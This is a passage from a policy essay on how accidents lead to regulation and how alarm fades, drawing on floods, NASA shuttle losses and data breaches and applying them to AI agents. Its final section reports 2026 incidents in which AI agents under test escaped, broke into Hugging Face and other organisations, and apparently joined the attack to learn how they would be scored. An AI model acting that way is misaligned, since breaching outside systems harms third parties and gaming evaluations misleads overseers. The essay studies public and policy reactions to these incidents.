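These results have several limitations. Two people independently judged from short summaries whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, and they agreed on only 52% of the laws. The analysis of direction used only the 37% that both called tightening or both called loosening. The estimates for tightening are imprecise, so there may be an effect that went undetected. Shootings with 10 or more deaths did lead to more tightening under both parties, but that finding is based on 11 observations. The comparison between states also would not show whether a famous shooting changed laws across the whole country.

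The sample also ends in 2014. In UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin says he expects the gun-control movement to be better prepared for later shootings, with specific policies to promote. If he is right, the same kind of event could have a different effect once the movement has organised.

The study suggests that an AI incident would not necessarily favour restrictions. After an attack by AI agents, some people will argue for limiting what agents may do. Others may argue that only faster and more independent agents can defend against such attacks, just as some legislators concluded that teachers should be armed to stop armed attackers. If the second group is better organised or closer to those in power, a frightening incident could lead to agents being given more permissions.

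### The same disaster in different countries

*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies, compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some responses were cosmetic and disguised government inaction, while others strengthened incentives, required companies to disclose more, reorganised government institutions or tightened safety standards. The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), presents crisis-driven regulation as a familiar pattern with a large literature. But because the responses varied so widely, knowing that a crisis led to new regulation is little guide to what governments actually changed.

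The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. The government split up the agency responsible for offshore drilling, which had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety. The House of Representatives passed a broad reform bill within about three months, but the Senate did not, and Congress never passed a safety law for offshore drilling comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez spill. The larger disaster led instead to new agencies and agency rules, which later governments can change more easily than a statute.

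The nuclear studies cover the United States, Germany, France and Japan (Balleisen, 2014). The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is especially useful for comparing countries because every government was reacting to the same event. Birkland notes that it revived debate about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, but that countries drew different conclusions. Germany closed reactors while the United States kept most of its own running, a difference that the accident alone can't explain.

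### Do rules made after accidents go too far?

One objection to regulating after a disaster is that frightened governments overreact. Germany's response to Fukushima is a prominent example, and economists have estimated its cost.

Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, then extended the lives of its reactors in 2010. It reversed the extension within months of Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if Germany had not shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

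The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the likelihood or cost of an accident to think these benefits justified the closures. An earlier version of the study, a 2019 working paper, estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from pollution deaths. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the policy did more harm than good.

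That conclusion depends heavily on what replaced the reactors. Coal is unusually harmful, and fewer people would have died in a country that could have used wind or solar power instead. The pattern resembles Gigerenzer's account of Americans who drove instead of flying after 11 September 2001. In both cases, people avoided a vivid danger by accepting one that killed people a few at a time and attracted less attention.

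Rules made after an incident can also fail to address what allowed it to happen. The September 11 hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. The first major law passed after the attacks, the USA Patriot Act, mainly expanded powers to investigate and prosecute terrorism, though Congress did later address both weaknesses. Birkland writes that conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks didn't begin until more than a year after them, and by the time it reported in 2004, Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security.

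Defenders of post-accident rules reply that accidents reveal risks that earlier rules ignored, and *Policy Shock* similarly notes that crises often reveal new evidence. This argument is strong for the 737 MAX, because the crashes exposed a dangerous design and a certification process that had failed to catch it. Nobody outside Boeing could easily have learned of either from a year of safe flights. The argument is weaker for Germany, where engineers already knew that reactors could melt down and no reactor faced a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. Germans could still reasonably have concluded that experts were too confident about nuclear safety in general. But on the figures from Jarvis and colleagues, one accident in Japan should not have changed the estimated risk enough to justify replacing reactors with coal.

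A law passed after an accident can also be worthwhile when the accident reveals nothing new. In 1933, American reformers already knew that the law let companies sell dangerous drugs, but they lacked the votes to change it. Luca and colleagues make the same point about shootings. A large response to a rare event may not be an overreaction if it breaks a deadlock over a change that people already wanted.

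After an AI agent destroys important data, a legislature might require a person to approve every action. But in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A rule that replaced the check with more requests for human approval could make accidents more likely, much as closing reactors led to more pollution. A rule would be more likely to help if an investigation identified the cause of the accident first.

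### Why some accidents lead to rules and others don't

The amount of harm is a poor predictor of how much new regulation follows when comparing different kinds of accident. Three Mile Island killed nobody but changed nuclear regulation, while Deepwater Horizon was a far larger spill than Exxon Valdez but led to less legislation. Harm matters more within one kind of accident, as the effect of each additional death in a mass shooting shows. Part of that effect may come from publicity. An extra hour of television news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the coverage.

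A proposal that is ready before the accident saves time and gives supporters something specific to demand, but it is not enough by itself. After Deepwater Horizon, a bill passed the House within months but did not become law.

People alarmed by an accident also need an institution that can act on their explanation of it. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, careless parents and poorly funded schools. Congress can't tell parents how to raise their children, and the constitutional protection of free speech makes it hard to restrict violent entertainment. It doesn't run schools either, and the gun lobby was strong enough to prevent serious gun control. Congress passed roughly what remained, which was harsher punishment and more money for school security. An AI incident may raise a similar problem if people blame competition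 between companies or countries, which no single legislature controls.

Whether an accident leads to new rules also depends on how opponents respond. Oil companies kept a low profile after the Exxon Valdez spill, when their position was hard to defend. The National Rifle Association openly resists new restrictions after shootings, arguing that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy or legislate in haste. Delay usually favours the existing rules, so a well-organised opponent may only have to hold out until news coverage fades.

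A second accident soon after the first makes it harder to argue that the first was bad luck. The second crash seems to have been decisive in the grounding of the 737 MAX. Kingdon noticed the same effect in his interviews with transport specialists. They mentioned plane crashes only in 1979, after a collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within about eight months.

Researchers identified most of these conditions by looking back at famous cases, so nobody knows how well they would predict the next law. The mass-shootings study provides the firmest evidence, and it suggests that control of the legislature affects both whether a law passes and whether it tightens or loosens the rules. For the AI bills of 2026, who had a proposal ready and who had the votes are therefore as important to know as how badly the incidents frightened people.

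## Why alarm fades and repeated incidents come to seem normal

People who want a new rule after an accident hurry because they expect others to lose interest. Some of the best measurements of how fast interest fades come from studies of floods. People who live near water must repeatedly decide how much money or convenience to give up for safety, and records of those decisions cover decades and, in one study, centuries.

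### How long caution lasts after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods. Homeowners can buy a separate policy, which they must renew every year at a price set by the federal government. A flood doesn't change the price, so the number of policies is a fair measure of how worried people are. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) used this measure to follow American communities through 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007.

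In communities hit by a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% that year and reached a modest peak of 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When another flood hit the same community, the same rise and fall followed.

A well-informed homeowner would have behaved differently. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood or a few dry years should change a resident's estimate of the risk only slightly. Unlike the observer in the earlier Bayesian example, who was judging a new system, these homeowners could have looked up the odds. Gallagher simulated people who knew 50 years of local flood history, and the changes in their beliefs did not match the insurance records. A model in which people give recent floods more weight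 fitted the records better.

Residents may forget old floods, or newcomers may replace the people who remember them. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed almost flat in shrinking ones, but the response to a flood did not differ significantly between counties with many arrivals and counties with few. Gallagher's records counted policies by community, so he couldn't see who had dropped them. If newcomers do matter, caution about AI agents could fade quickly even if nobody forgets an incident. The number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026, and at that rate most people using an agent a year after an incident would have started after it happened.

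Some people bought insurance because of floods they had only heard about. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the number of policies rose about a third as much as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted six years. The increase did not depend on whether the two places had similar flood histories. News of a disaster elsewhere can make people more cautious for years, but they may not consider whether it bears on their own risk.

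Other researchers found a similar pattern with different timing. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) estimates that insurance adoption rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster. The increase had disappeared after five years, and sooner in inland states. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also describes an effect that fades quickly. How long the effect appears to last depends partly on the method, because a small remaining effect is easier to detect in a larger or more precise dataset.

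House prices follow a similar pattern. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of Dougherty County, Georgia, where homes in the floodplain lost value after a major flood in 1994. Within four to six years, or up to nine in some versions of the analysis, buyers stopped demanding a discount. Okmyung Bin and Craig Landry found the same complete recovery in their own research. Landry told Time that they had expected the discount to shrink but not to vanish.

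The longest record covers nine centuries in the Czech lands. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined where people founded 1,293 settlements over that period, which included seven extreme floods. In the 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream than before, but in the next 25 years they went back to about the old height. The researchers suggest that the memory of a flood influences decisions only while people who saw it are alive.

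| Sign of caution | First response | Time until it faded |
|---|---|---|
| Flood insurance in the United States (Gallagher) | 9% more policies | About 9 years |
| Flood insurance in the United States (Choi and colleagues) | 7% higher take-up | 5 years |
| House prices in Dougherty County (Bakkensen and colleagues) | Lower prices in the floodplain | 4–6 years |
| Sites of new Czech settlements (Fanta and colleagues) | Higher ground | 25–50 years |

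The Czech result is the least secure. Settlements in a comparison area outside the flood region also moved uphill, even more than those within it, so something other than fear of the river may have caused the move. The share of new settlements inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. The founders' grandchildren may also have remembered the floods but decided that they needed daily access to water more than protection from a disaster that came once in several generations.

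All four responses rose sharply and then faded, although nine years is a long time in AI development. Temporary caution can also have permanent effects if people build it into something that lasts, just as a village built on a hill stays there after its inhabitants stop worrying about floods.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs thought that political attention rises and falls in a similar way. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public alarm about most American domestic "crises" has less to do with changes in real conditions than with a regular cycle of growing interest followed by boredom. He was writing about the environment, and his article appeared soon after the first Earth Day (Gupta, 2015).

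Downs divided the cycle into five stages, illustrated here with an invented example of a polluted river. In the pre-problem stage, the river is already filthy, but only specialists and a few residents care. In the second stage, which Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", thousands of dead fish wash up in a city centre, and the public is horrified but confident that the government can soon clean up the river. In the third stage, people learn that a clean river would mean closing a factory and paying higher water bills. Interest gradually declines in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the river gets little attention, though any agency created to clean it up may still be at work.

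In this account, people can lose interest while still remembering the dead fish, partly because they learn what a solution would require. The same could happen to someone who goes back to approving every command after an agent deletes her files. She may remember the loss clearly and still stop checking each command after a week because the work takes twice as long.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for it in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak in changes. Two-thirds of those in environmental policy, for example, came in the 1970s and early 1980s. The peaks usually came at or just after the height of public concern.

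Activity declined after a peak but did not return to its old level. In five policy areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Downs would have expected this, since he thought problems that had been through the cycle kept receiving more attention than undiscovered ones. The figure is rough, however, because "before" covers only 1933 to 1939 for defence and foreign affairs, so the increase there may have more to do with the Cold War than with any cycle. Education is also one of the five areas, but its busiest decade was the last in the data, which leaves no later decade to compare. A reorganised agency may also be weaker than the one it replaced.

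Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs left unclear whether governments act before or after the public discovers the costs. If the public discovers them first, it may lose interest before anything has changed. If the government has already created an agency, that agency has employees, a budget and people who depend on it, so it does not close just because news coverage fades.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

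People inside an organisation sometimes feel little alarm at an incident because they have seen the same fault many times and stopped treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called it the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it as a gradual process in which people redefine something abnormal as normal. Rehberger later applied the phrase to AI vendors.

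The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters had joints that relied on rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. The joints were designed so that the gas would not damage the rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), that first decision set the precedent. Afterwards, engineers took further damage as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted, and each time a shuttle returned safely with slightly worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. NASA had once given the joint its highest risk rating, but it later lowered the rating, and a month before Challenger's last flight it removed the problem from its tracking system.

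Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the warnings engineers received did not look like warnings at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by flights with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Frequent damage came to seem routine, and damage under unusual conditions seemed unlikely to happen again. In January 1985, for instance, a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad. Hot gas eroded the main O-ring in one joint and reached the backup ring behind it. NASA decided that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again.

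A year later, on the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

### Reform, then foam

NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, set up a system to record every anomaly, and let engineers take part in the entire pre-launch review. Astronauts moved into management, and the managers responsible for the launch were transferred or retired early. NASA also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and to put safety ahead of schedule.

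During these years, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the fragile tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The design did not allow for this either. But NASA had expected from the beginning to replace damaged tiles and had budgeted for it, so the foam looked like a maintenance problem. Managers called it "in-family", meaning within their previous experience. NASA had introduced this category after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less.

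In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck one of a space shuttle's boosters. Managers had recorded earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank as formal anomalies, but they put this one in a less serious category. They also postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight. When Columbia took off in January 2003, foam hit its wing about 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

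Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, 87 shuttle missions returned safely, and in September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Counting Columbia, two of 113 shuttle flights had ended in disaster. Even if every flight had carried that average risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about one in five.

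The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring or cracked parts that clearly threatened the shuttle. The redesigned joint held and did not cause the second accident, but the wider caution that might have led NASA to investigate the foam had faded. A company could similarly fix the exact weakness that let an agent delete a database while growing used to agents that exceed their instructions in other ways.

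This comparison relies heavily on Vaughan's interpretation. She largely wrote the Board's chapter on the similarities between the accidents, so the Board's report is not independent support for her theory. She also acknowledges that someone looking back from a disaster cannot see any accidents the reforms prevented. Still, the records of how NASA downgraded both problems are hard to explain without some process like the one she describes.

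### When a near miss reassures people

The cold launch in 1985 and the foam strike in October 2002 were both near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Each exposed a fatal weakness in the shuttle, and each time NASA concluded that it could survive.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this reaction in experiments published in 2008. Participants, including some who worked for NASA, rated a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck much more favourably than one who had made the same decisions but whose mission had failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and were more willing to choose a risky option than people who didn't, even though the near misses had shown them that the danger was real.

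In later work with Matthew Cronin (2012), Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect depended on how people understood the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes, cruises and offshore oil drilling.

People can take the same storm as evidence that they are safe or that they are at risk. A homeowner whose house survives may conclude that it is strong, but she may think differently if a falling tree crushes the car outside. Home buyers sometimes treat a near miss as a warning. Bakkensen and colleagues cite a study of a county that narrowly escaped a disaster, where the price of homes in flood zones fell by 19% relative to other homes in the county. Prices near rivers in St. Louis County, Missouri, fell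 by less, 6–10%, after an actual flood, but the two figures are hard to compare because the places and methods differ.

Whether repetition makes people less cautious therefore seems to depend on how the earlier incidents ended. Choi and colleagues found that a flood increased insurance substantially more when there had also been one the year before. Two floods in a row cause damage twice, while NASA's engineers had seen dozens of anomalies followed by safe landings. An agent that runs a forbidden command in a test and breaks nothing is closer to the NASA case. Its developers are more likely to treat the result as a warning if the report describes what would have happened on a live system, rather than only the lack of damage.

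### Data breaches and the fatigue they are supposed to cause

Most failures of AI agents may be less dramatic than a lost space shuttle and more like data breaches, which happen constantly and spread the harm thinly. When someone steals a million customer records, most customers lose nothing they can identify, and the few who later suffer fraud often can't tell which breach caused it.

Commentators often say that the public has "breach fatigue", meaning people have received so many notices about stolen data that they no longer react. Some evidence supports this. In a 2016 survey by the research institute RAND, only 11% of people who had received a notice said they had stopped dealing with the company responsible.

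The same survey is also evidence against fatigue, since 62% said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, which warns people of suspicious activity in their name. People seem willing to act when a precaution is free and easy. Leaving a bank or hospital is much harder, and it doesn't recover data that a thief already has. A single survey can't show fatigue, because that would require evidence that the same people responded less to their fifth notice than to their first, and that they did so because they were weary rather than because they had already taken sensible precautions.

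Legislators acted on data breaches even though reactions to individual breaches were weak. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and by 2018 every American state had a similar law. Legislators could copy an existing text, and few companies wanted to argue publicly against telling customers. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

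The laws made companies disclose breaches, but most did not limit how much data a company could collect. In the terms used for AI, they raised the baseline of caution without withdrawing the main permission. They also increased the number of notices people receive, so if breach fatigue exists, the laws may have contributed to it, much as a repeated distraction revives a habituated reflex less each time.

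### What lasts when attention does not

A precaution is more likely to last if it continues when nobody thinks about it. Flood insurance doesn't, because a policy ends unless the homeowner pays again. Gallagher suggests policies that last several years or renew automatically, which would keep people insured after their alarm had faded. With AI agents, the permission, not the precaution, currently continues by default, because "don't ask again" has no end date. If permissions expired after a month, a developer would have to decide to extend them.

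Like automatic renewal, a statute keeps a rule in place unless someone acts to remove it. To remove the safety requirement in the 1938 drug law, opponents would have needed a majority in Congress, even if the public had forgotten Elixir Sulfanilamide. Liability can also outlast public attention. A shipowner who would have to pay for an oil spill has a reason to be careful even when nobody mentions the Exxon Valdez.

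Permanent investigators and mandatory reporting help by finding new problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents whether or not they make the news. It does not regulate the airlines, so it has less reason to defend earlier regulatory decisions, though it can only recommend changes, not order them. Mandatory reporting can help investigators notice a pattern in events that would each seem minor to the company involved. But reporting is of little use unless someone has the job of looking for trends. NASA also recorded its anomalies, yet its engineers examined foam strikes one at a time.

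Victims or relatives who organise can keep up the pressure for much longer than the press. After a Continental Airlines commuter flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people, relatives of the dead campaigned for stricter rules. Congress passed a law the next year that led to a requirement of 1,500 flight hours for most new airline pilots. When some members of Congress tried to relax the requirement more than a decade later, the families opposed them, and the requirement survived. But families bereaved by a plane crash can find one another easily, whereas people whose data an AI agent has leaked may not know that they are victims.

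None of these arrangements is permanent. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office at NASA headquarters with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and, as Vaughan explains, were funded by the activities they were supposed to check.

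The rest of the reform eroded without anyone repealing it. NASA's budget rose after the accident and then fell. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, while the new International Space Station put the programme under pressure to launch on time. NASA cut safety staff and transferred more of their work to contractors. The growing number of successful flights made the cuts easier to justify. Vaughan says ordinary forgetting may also have played a part, but that nobody can tell how much.

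The Board recommended an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA had heard that a recommendation like this was coming and had begun to design a new safety centre before the report came out. The centre was not the independent authority the Board wanted, so NASA had to start work on a second organisation.

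## Public opinion and politics after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into the computers of several organisations that had no connection to the tests. Research on earlier disasters suggests that such incidents would cause considerable alarm, because the technology was new, experts disagreed about it in public, and the companies running the tests seemed to have lost control of them. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, and AI bills were already before Congress, so researchers can compare opinion and legislation before and after the incidents. But the incidents' effect is hard to isolate, because warnings from AI researchers, job losses, disputes over data centres and a national election occurred in the same months.

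### What happened

The best-known attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them.

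On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Some incidents involved government systems, including a Medicare portal. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites.

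The Hugging Face attack comes fairly close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since the public learned of it within days. Anthropic's breaches fit less well, because at least three months passed between the first breach and the announcement. In the best-documented cases, the harm fell on the organisations whose systems the agents entered. Few people could picture themselves as the victim, unlike in the Tylenol poisonings. The incidents did, however, appear to involve bad management, which Burns and colleagues found to matter more than casualties.

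### Polls that asked the same question twice

Many polls from that autumn found that the public was worried, but the questions in most of them were asked only once, so those polls can't show whether the incidents had made people more worried.

Comparing different polls is not a reliable way to measure changes in opinion. In a September Ipsos poll for Reuters, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The difference does not mean that concern rose by 18 points in a few weeks, because half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the other poll chose a side.

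Several pollsters repeated a question from before July, including Quinnipiac University in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos repeated two questions from August 2025. The results appear in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and, for military uses of AI, in UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？*.

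| Question | Before the July attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
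| AI needs more regulation (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |

The question about AI getting out of control is the closest to what happened in July, and the answers hardly changed. One possible reason is that most voters already expected AI to escape human control, so they learned little when some agents did. The two polls were also 14 months apart, so they would not show a jump in concern in late July that had faded by October.

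Opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose eight points between August 2025 and October 2026. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 4,446 adults in the first poll, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), and 4,506 in the second, including 3,526 registered voters. With samples of that size, a change of eight points is far more than chance would produce. The question is also about what the government should let AI decide. But a war with Iran took place between the two polls, and respondents may have been thinking of that war rather than the hacking of a software company.

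### Did the three-point rise in September mean anything?

The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society attracted attention because the share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Pollsters question a sample, so two polls can differ by a few points even when nobody has changed their mind. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

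where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people questioned. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, which gives a standard error of about 1.36 points. If the August poll was the same size, its standard error was about 1.34 points. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1.36² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.9 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 3.8 points, so the rise of 3 points falls inside it. If opinion had not changed at all, a difference this large in either direction would still turn up about 12% of the time. A larger August sample of 4,500 people would shrink the margin only to about 3.0 points, making the result borderline. Rounding adds to the doubt, since the unrounded gap between the two samples could be anything from 2 to 4 points.

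The comparison also starts too late to show the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before August. Reuters/Ipsos had been asking the question since March, and September's 39% was the highest figure so far, but the Reuters report doesn't give the readings from March to July. Without them, it is impossible to say whether August's 36% was itself a jump or in line with earlier months.

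Navigator's figures are firmer evidence of a change. Support for more regulation rose 6 points. If Navigator questioned about 1,000 people each time, a typical size for such polls, the margin of error for that change would be about 4.2 points. In October, majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent AI users. But 60% of respondents had already wanted it in December 2025, so most of this support existed well before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

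### More attention than new belief

The largest change in the table is the rise in the share of people who thought politicians should make AI a priority. Navigator asked about this more often than about anything else, and the additional results show when the rise occurred.

| Navigator poll | Share naming AI among the top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
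| October 2026 | 21% |

Only 4 points of the 14-point rise had come by August, after the Hugging Face attack and several months of other news. The other 10 came in the next two months. If the attack had been the main cause and attention had faded as it does after floods, the August figure should have been higher than the later one. But news of the incidents continued after July. METR and OpenAI published their investigations in late August, and the disclosure about government websites came in September, so the later rise could still be partly a response to agents misbehaving.

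People can come to see an issue as more important without changing what they believe about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 voters that ended on 3 June, more than a month before the attack. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher. These voters already believed AI was dangerous, so a hacking incident could only remind them of the danger.

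That matters for how long the change will last, because attention is the part of public concern that fades in Downs's cycle. The 21% was also still far below the 61% who named inflation and the cost of living. The repeated questions end in October, three months after the attack. It is too early to tell whether the rise is temporary or lasting by the standard of the flood studies, in which caution took years to disappear.

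The one clear example of a lasting rise in concern about AI came after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and no accident caused it. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. By the definition used here, the public's baseline of concern had been reset, yet autonomy creep continued during those three years.

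Pew's latest survey (Pew Research Center, 2026) questioned 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It is a good baseline for measuring the effect of July's events once Pew asks the question again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides another baseline. Annenberg asked about 1,300 people the same questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended the day before OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

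### How worried people were in the autumn

The one-off polls still show where concern stood. In a late-September survey of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

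The 73% who rated hacking a high risk may reflect the incidents, since hacking is what the agents had done, and fewer people (65%) rated job losses a high risk. Without an earlier poll for comparison, though, the figure might just reflect decades of news about human hackers. Two months after the most publicised case of agents acting on their own, Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who said autonomous agents.

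Half the respondents in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll also said AI was good for them personally. People who disapprove of AI may still give an agent more to do at work, just as the operators went on using automatic controls they distrusted.

### Other reasons for concern

By September, the incidents were competing for attention with a second AI story. Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed.

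Almost every autumn poll came after these warnings. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay. Of its 2,064 respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% favoured a pause in development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its results as the public's reaction to that week's warnings, and its summary does not mention any hack.

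The warnings and the incidents may not be separate causes. People probably found Coxon's fears easier to believe because agents had recently escaped from a test, and some of the people giving warnings may have had the attack in mind. In the framework of Kasperson and colleagues, worried employees and executives are among the "stations" that amplify the signal from an event. The distinction still matters for predicting how people will react to the next incident. If the public reacted mainly to the warnings, a similar attack that no insider comments on might draw little reaction.

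Fear that AI will take jobs predates both stories. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But in YouGov (2026), 63% expected fewer jobs in February 2026, about the same as five months earlier. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 positions in one day in April, and that both cited investment in AI. By October, 84% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration. Navigator's 66% would include people who want AI regulated because of layoffs as well as people frightened by rogue agents.

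People oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, for more local reasons. They are noisy, use a lot of electricity and can raise their neighbours' bills. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that this opposition and the fear of extinction are separate forms of hostility to the same technology. If so, an incident could increase the fear of extinction without affecting opposition to data centres.

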